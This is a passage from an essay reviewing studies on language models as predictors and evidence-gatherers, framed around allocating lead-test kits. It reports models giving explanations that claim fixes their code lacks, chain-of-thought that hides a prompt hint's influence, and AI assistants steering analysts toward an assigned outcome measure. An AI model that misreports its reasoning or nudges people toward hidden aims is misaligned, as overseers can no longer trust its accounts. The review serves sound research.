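| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | Table | 0.86 (GPT-4o) | 0.94 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | Notes from the first day | 0.91 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.88 |

On tabular data, the fitted models still outperformed the language models when they had many past cases to learn from. When Zhu's team gave the fitted models only ten examples, the best of them scored 0.80, below GPT-4o. *REACT-LLM* (2025) found a similar advantage for statistical models when it tested 15 language models on seven clinical tasks. Only one language model beat the best statistical model, on one task and one of three measures, by 0.854 to 0.847.

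When given notes, the language models did better than the fitted model in the last row. That model is an older language model that had been trained on notes from the same hospital, which makes the result more impressive. Zhu and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.98 for using discharge summaries to identify patients who had died in hospital. But doctors write the summary at the end of the stay, so this task tests reading comprehension rather than prediction.

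Zhu's team also had GPT-5 predict which patients would return within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.66 with the table alone, 0.86 with the summary alone and 0.74 with both. Adding the table to the summary made the predictions worse, so GPT-5 did not combine the two sources well. This is the reverse of the complaint about lead testing. The layout and order of the evidence also affected performance.

A language model might still add general knowledge that a table of recorded facts lacks. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this on data about defendants and reoffending. The language model's predictions explained nothing about reoffending beyond what the recorded facts and a statistical model built from them already explained. This was a hard test, though, because none of the recorded facts predicted reoffending well either.

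Health departments have results from thousands of children's blood tests for lead, and fitted models do best with that much outcome data. Asking a language model to judge the whole case makes more sense when the evidence is mostly prose and few outcomes are recorded.

### Letting the model code the evidence

Another option is to have the model turn prose into indicators and let a formula combine them. The idea predates language models. In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished collecting evidence from combining it, and suggested that clinicians might contribute most by supplying judgments for a formula to use. Hillel Einhorn, who ran the study of Hodgkin's biopsies, made the same case in 1972 and called the approach "expert measurement and mechanical combination".

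Sawyer and Einhorn needed experts to do the coding because machines could not read. Recht mentions that as late as 1986, Meehl described computers as barely able to recognise printed characters. A language model can now do the coding.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compared this approach with direct judgment. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each case itself. In the other, it wrote ten yes-or-no questions, answered them for each case, and passed the answers to a logistic regression. It revised the questions over several rounds after seeing which cases the regression misclassified.

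| Task | Model classifies directly | Model answers ten questions, formula combines |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (two classes) | 50.7% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Emotion in online comments (seven classes) | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Topic of a news story (four classes) | 89.7% | 81.3% |

On credit risk, direct judgment was no better than chance, because the model called about four in five applicants risky. The formula corrected this, but it was fitted to about 400 cases with known answers, while the model classifying directly had none. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using a fixed rule and how much came from fitting. The credit reports already consisted of numbers, but Butler's team did not test an ordinary formula on them. For news topics, reducing a story to ten yes-or-no answers evidently lost useful information.

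The formula can be no better than the coding. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) checked the coding on 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. Relins and Birks wanted to know how many incidents involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. The data were too sensitive to leave a secure computer, so they used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained further on examples from Boston police reports.

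The model coded each piece of text five times for each indicator, and Relins and Birks sorted the results into "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence". A reviewer then checked 250 pieces. The last two columns show the share of incidents with any evidence of the problem, before and after correction.

| Indicator | Reviewer agreed with "no evidence" | Reviewer agreed with "uncertain" | Reviewer agreed with "strong evidence" | Model's estimate | Corrected estimate |
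|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model was excellent at ruling out problems, and its confident answers were usually correct, except about drugs. Most of its mistakes were false positives in uncertain cases. It misclassified a hotel stay as homelessness and a hospital visit as mental illness.

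To correct the totals, Relins and Birks worked out how often the reviewer had changed each label and applied those rates to the whole collection. Such corrections can greatly change an allocation. Suppose the force split a team of outreach workers between homelessness and alcohol in proportion to the number of incidents. It would assign 45% of the team to homelessness using the model's counts (290 for homelessness and 353 for alcohol), but 26% using the corrected counts (87 and 244).

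The correction works for totals because the mistakes follow a pattern, but it can't identify which logs the model got wrong. Relins and Birks therefore advise against using the labels to decide individual cases. Their review was limited because only one person judged the labels, and that person had already seen the model's choices. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes.

For lead testing, a department would want to know whether the model's false alarms are spread evenly. If the model wrongly reports peeling paint in one article out of ten everywhere, the ranking of neighbourhoods should change little. But if the errors occur mainly for neighbourhoods with a bad reputation, they bring back the bias that the formula was supposed to keep out. Fitting the formula to blood tests would reduce the weight of an unreliable indicator, but hand-picked weights don't adjust in this way.

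A department can also have the model write a program that codes the documents. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026), a language model searches for short programs that extract useful facts from long documents, and a statistical model combines the results with existing indicators. The programs run without the language model, so they always code the same document the same way.

### Letting the model write the formula

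A language model can also write the whole formula, including the code that fits it to past records. The result is fully mechanical, because anyone can read the code and run it again. The model's judgment then matters in deciding what the formula should predict.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied an easy mistake to make at this stage. Suppose the invented town has 100 homes with peeling paint, and inspectors have had the paint removed from 60 of them. Children later have elevated lead in 6 of those 60 homes and in 12 of the other 40. A formula fitted to all the records puts the risk in homes with peeling paint at 18%. If the rate in other homes is 20%, the formula will treat peeling paint as a sign of lower risk. But to decide where to intervene next, a department needs to know the risk in homes with peeling paint where nobody intervened, which is 12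 in 40, or 30%.

The usual remedy is to fit the formula only to cases without the intervention:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

*X* is the recorded facts about a case, *Y* is the outcome, *T* is 1 if someone intervened and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) is the outcome the case would have had without intervention. The equation holds only if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to intervene was unrelated to any risk those facts don't capture. If the inspectors went first to the homes that looked worst, for reasons nobody wrote down, the outcomes in the other 40 homes will understate the danger.

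Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for three settings where past decisions had affected the outcomes. The table shows how often the code accounted for this effect when the prompt contained no hint of it.

| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

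When the prompt specified what to predict, what to assume and how to do the fitting, 99% to 100% of the programs were correct. For the newer models, describing the intervention and how the department would use the predictions was nearly always enough. The models could evidently solve the problem but did not reliably recognize that it needed solving without such guidance.

A model's explanation can mention a problem that its code does not fix. In the child-welfare setting, 57% of the newer models' responses to prompts without a hint mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but did not properly account for this in the code. An official who read only the explanation could easily think the formula accounted for it.

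A department also cannot count on its analysts to object. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned AI assistants an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure. A department that wants to know the risk to children in homes where nobody has intervened should therefore specify that in the prompt.

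## Models that choose their own evidence and write their own reasons

A health department can put its blood-test figures in the prompt. An official who uses a deep research mode may instead let the model find them, as Afane and colleagues did. The model then chooses its own evidence, whereas Meehl's comparison requires someone to fix the evidence beforehand. The model also writes the only account of how it reached its answer.

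### How a search breaks the fixed case

Suppose an official asks a model to search the web and divide 1,000 test kits among the four neighbourhoods of the invented town. The model can make errors of **gathering**, where it collects the wrong evidence, and errors of **combining**, where it draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence it has.

| Step | What can go wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
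| The model writes a query | It asks about "areas at risk of lead poisoning", but the health department titled its table "Blood lead surveillance by district" | Gathering |
| A search engine returns a ranked list of pages | News stories fill the top of the list, and the table is far below them | Gathering |
| The model opens some pages and receives extracts | An extract ends before the table begins, or comes from an old copy of the page | Gathering |
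| The model takes figures from the extracts | It records 30 per 1,000 as 30% | Gathering, since a wrong figure enters the file |
| The model searches again or stops | It stops with figures for only two neighbourhoods | Gathering |
| The model weighs a few figures against a lot of prose | An article counts for more than it can predict | Combining |
| The model divides the kits | It adds up indicators that it should multiply | Combining |

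Meehl's question concerns only the steps in the last two rows, but a search can fail long before those steps. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing public data, explains that official repositories use inconsistent descriptions and may require a query as exact as "diagnosed hypertension prevalence in individuals aged 18+". When the system finds no match, it broadens the search, for example from a county to its state. That may be sensible for many questions, but not for ranking a town's neighbourhoods, because the town's average doesn't show how they differ.

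The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. If a model gives an early article too much weight, it may search for more articles like it and stop before finding the table. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the first documents matter. They connected a publicly available deep research agent to a fixed collection of documents for and against various claims. Each search had two versions, one with the supporting documents first in the results and one with the opposing documents first.

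Both versions began with the same query. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, and the agent had read a different sequence of documents in 75%. Xiao's team scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). The average score of the first two documents read differed by 0.58 between the two versions, although both searched the same collection. A report based on either set could cite every document accurately and still be one-sided.

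### A correct weighing of incomplete evidence

A model can also combine its evidence perfectly and still send the kits to the wrong places. Suppose each neighbourhood in the invented town has 500 untested children. The health department's table gives this year's elevated results per 1,000 tests as 40 in Northside, 30 in Eastgate, 20 in Riverbank and 10 in Hilltop, but the model never finds the table. It finds only the town's average, 25 per 1,000, and an article about derelict houses in Riverbank.

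Suppose also that neighbourhoods with such articles average 31 elevated results per 1,000, and neighbourhoods without them average 23. The best estimate from this evidence is 31 for Riverbank and 23 for each of the others. The model sends Riverbank 500 kits, enough for every untested child, and splits the rest evenly among the other neighbourhoods.

The last column below shows how many cases each allocation would find if the untested children had the rates the town measured a year later, which were 36, 28, 27 and 8 per 1,000.

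| What the model found | Northside | Eastgate | Riverbank | Hilltop | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town average and article | 167 | 167 | 500 | 166 | 25.5 |
| Town average only | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 24.8 |
| Health department's table, with or without the article | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |

The model missed the table and so found 6.5 fewer cases, about a fifth of the total. It had no neighbourhood figures, and using the article helped it find slightly more cases. But anyone who saw half the kits go to Riverbank, and the article among the references, would probably conclude that the model had chosen a narrative over data. Removing the article would seem to confirm this, because Riverbank's share would fall from 500 kits to 250.

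### Which sources models pick

Chatbots that search the web usually cite only a few pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports averages of one to eight sources per answer. In real conversations, the chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports an average of 4.3 links per answer across 55,936 questions. Deep research modes read far more pages, but they still choose which ones to open and when to stop.

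In the first study, agents cited sites that were better known than their search results as a whole. In the second, AI search engines linked to less popular sites, on average, than traditional search engines did. These findings can both be true, because an agent may pick the best-known sites from a list of fairly obscure ones. Neither finding shows whether agents find official data.

Models also favour particular sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For instance, most preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

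Song's team then looked at pairs of results where one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Relabelling the same result with a preferred site's name made models choose it more often, so the name itself affected their choices.

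A preference for certain sources can be reasonable, since a health department's website deserves more trust on blood tests than an estate agent's blog. The experiment did not include official statistics, so it does not show whether models would favour the health department or a well-known newspaper.

### Prose, tables and statistics

Early evidence supported the worry that models' answers tend to follow prose that merely sounds relevant. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web extracts with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Models gave an extract's answer more often after a line was added stating that the extract was about the question. Adding scientific references did not have this effect, and sometimes had the opposite one.

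The format of evidence also affects a model's answers. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten mostly small models two contradictory claims, one supported by ordinary text and the other by a table or another structured format. When a model's answer favored only one claim, it favored the text over the table about 60% of the time on average. Tables with more entries were favored more often. Health departments usually publish their figures in tables, so a model with this bias might give those figures too little weight even after finding them.

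Other studies suggest that models give more weight to text that contains statistics. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which rewriting a page to include statistics and quotations raised its rank in AI-powered search. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether the statistics have to make sense. Six models were shown a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as how common a disease was, and one disagreed with the other three. Sometimes that source gave only a number, and sometimes it also described a sound method, with or without supporting statistics.

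The number alone had almost no influence. A description of the method moved the models' estimates most of the way towards the dissenting source, and valid statistics moved them further. When Pradhan and Goley replaced the valid statistics with impossible ones, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size, the impossible ones added about 74% as much influence. Most of the models could spot the impossible figures in two of the three scenarios when asked to review the claim by itself. Telling them to check the statistics did not solve the problem, because models that became more sceptical of impossible figures also trusted valid ones less.

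This result counts against the idea that a moving article will generally outweigh a table. A more likely danger for a health department is a report whose precise figures are wrong or measure something other than lead, such as vacant buildings. However, the experiment placed all the evidence in one conversation and did not include a vivid description of a place.

### Old figures and little-known places

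The lead study also reported that models cited outdated figures. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using 144 questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a record. In one experiment, they gave models the pages needed for the answer along with various misleading ones. GPT-5.4-mini's results when it answered directly were typical.

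| Pages the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the pages needed | 70.8% |
| Also outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Also outdated pages and pages on slightly different questions | 55.6% |
| Also republished and invented claims, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little harm in the experiment, partly because the models checked the dates. For lead, checking dates could make a model favour a recent story that repeats old figures or gives a single figure for the whole state. Such stories resemble the pages that did more harm.

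Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an AI search service has read the current version of a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined whether such services were answering from old copies of 90 public pages. The method worked only for Anthropic's service, which reports when it fetched each page. For the others, the researchers could not reliably distinguish an outdated answer from a wrong one.

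Some places also have less written about them. The closest evidence is *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten search agents on 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The researchers suspect that models have seen fewer official local sources in training, but did not test this. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 percentage points worse on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better.

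A similar gap could exist between neighbourhoods in a city, but its size is unknown because none of these studies measured how much has been written about each one.

Hu's and Liu's teams also reached different conclusions about which kind of error is more common. Liu's team traced 72.1% of the wrong answers to retrieval. Hu's team examined the mistakes of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the main problem came after retrieval, when conflicting pages misled models that already had the evidence they needed. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In Liu's study, a single official page held each answer, and a model could retrieve at most ten pages. In Hu's, conflicting versions of the same fact were common, and the two models used their companies' own search tools.

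A search for lead figures could fail in both ways. The model needs a particular table from a local agency, as in Liu's study, and may then find several that cover different years or define an elevated result differently, as in Hu's.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

If a report recommends Riverbank and describes its decline, the decline may not have caused the recommendation. The model may have favoured Riverbank because of associations with its name and then written the kind of paragraph that reports on lead poisoning usually contain. An article the report never cites may also have affected the recommendation.

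Researchers call a stated reason **faithful** if it reflects what produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. If a model misreads 30 per 1,000 as 30%, writes this down and allocates the kits accordingly, its stated reason is faithful but incorrect.

Most experiments on faithfulness have examined the **chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than finished reports. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two influential experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The bias changed models' answers, but their stated reasoning did not reflect it. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same anyway, the written steps probably did not produce it. How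 often the answer stayed the same varied between models and tasks.

Later results are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models frequently use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't reach the answer without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the test used only one type of hint.

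For lead testing, this suggests trusting some parts of a report more than others. A model may well need written steps to add up weighted indicators for 77 Chicago neighbourhoods, so its account of that calculation is more likely to be faithful than its explanation for calling a neighbourhood "vulnerable", a label it can apply without written steps.

Even an accurate criticism in the reasoning may not affect the answer. In one of Pradhan and Goley's examples, most sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly small margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" in its reasoning but still estimated retention at 52–55%, close to the analyst's figure. In this scenario, three Claude models questioned the margin in 15% to 29% of their answers, and still endorsed the source in 48% to 77% of those answers.

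Asking a model how convincing each piece of evidence is may not help either. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate individual extracts, the ratings had little relation to which extracts changed the models' answers. *Position* (2026) describes a better check, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the decisive factor given in a report is Riverbank's decline, a researcher can replace the article about it and run the model again. Repeating this with random assignment is the test for a narrative override.

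### What explanations do to human reviewers

Afane and colleagues recommend that people check a model's allocation. But the people who check it will often read the model's explanation first.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Some judged whether a student would pass a course, and others judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters of the participants also read an explanation from the model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

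The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the extremely persuasive style did not increase this effect. In an analysis not planned in advance, explanations raised the rate at which people followed wrong predictions by at least as much as the rate for correct ones.

An explanation can make reviewers follow a model more often without making them more accurate, even when the model is usually right. Suppose the model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes reviewers follow it 3 percentage points more often when it is right and 7 points more often when it is wrong. They gain 70 × 0.03 = 2.1 correct answers and lose 30 × 0.07 = 2.1. They look more confident in the model and catch fewer of its mistakes, but their overall accuracy is the same.

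The participants were not officials, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the participants could see all the facts the model had used and got immediate feedback, advantages that an official reading a deep research report may lack. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed some faulty scores partly because they could look up the families' records.

A department that wants an independent check should therefore have reviewers study the blood-test figures and write down their own ranking before opening the model's report. It could also plant a few errors in practice reports to measure how many the reviewers catch. The experiment tested neither measure, but both address the problem it found.

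### An experiment that separates the causes

A researcher can vary two things at once to find out why a model that searches for its own evidence departs from a score. In half of the runs, she supplies the neighbourhood figures and scores in the prompt, and in the other half, the model has to search for them. Within each half, some runs include narratives about the neighbourhoods, and others include neutral articles of the same length instead.

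She cannot remove articles from the public web, so she needs a closed collection of pages, like the one Xiao's team used, that includes the health department's table in every run. She also has to record every page the model opens and tell it how to allocate kits based on the scores.

Let *D* be the number of kits, out of 1,000, that the model sends to neighbourhoods other than those the scores imply. These invented averages show what different patterns would mean.

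| *D* with figures supplied, no narratives | *D* with figures supplied, narratives | *D* with search, no narratives | *D* with search, narratives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 50 | 250 | Narratives override the scores |
| 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 | The model fails to find the figures or misreads them |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 300 | Narratives matter only when the model has to search |
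| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | The model has a different aim, or associates place names with risk |

The effect of narratives on combining is the difference between the first two columns, because the model has the figures in both. The extra effect that narratives have during a search is

(*D* with search and narratives − *D* with search only) − (*D* with figures and narratives − *D* with figures only)

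This is (300 − 100) − (50 − 50) = 200 kits in the third row and zero in the others. The record of pages the model opened can help explain those 200 kits. If the model opens the table less often when the collection contains alarming articles, the articles are diverting its search. If it misses the table equally often with or without them, it is probably using the articles in place of the table, as in the example of the missing table.

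Real results could mix these patterns, and some effects may take many runs to measure. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment 4,800 times, varying whether the agent chose its own documents and whether it decided when to stop. The effect of letting it choose documents was moderately repeatable, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was barely repeatable.

Afane and colleagues had results only for the fourth column. Experiments such as the one by Carletti and colleagues supplied the evidence but did not use real narratives.

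### Experts gather evidence too

One could reply that the fixed case was always artificial, because experts also look for evidence. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed their students, and the nurse found her newspaper article on her own. Grove's review included studies in which experts had more information than the formula, and the extra information made little difference to how well they did against it. On this view, it should not matter much that models search for evidence too.

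But those experts had everything the formula had, while a model that searches for its own evidence may not find the figures the formula uses. Grove's finding therefore suggests that a model with the key figures may gain little from reading more, but it doesn't show how much worse a model would do without them. Even a model with those figures might gain more than the finding suggests, since doctors probably do benefit from examining their patients.

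A department can bring a model closer to the position of Grove's experts by putting its own table in the prompt and letting the model search for anything the table leaves out, such as a recent demolition.
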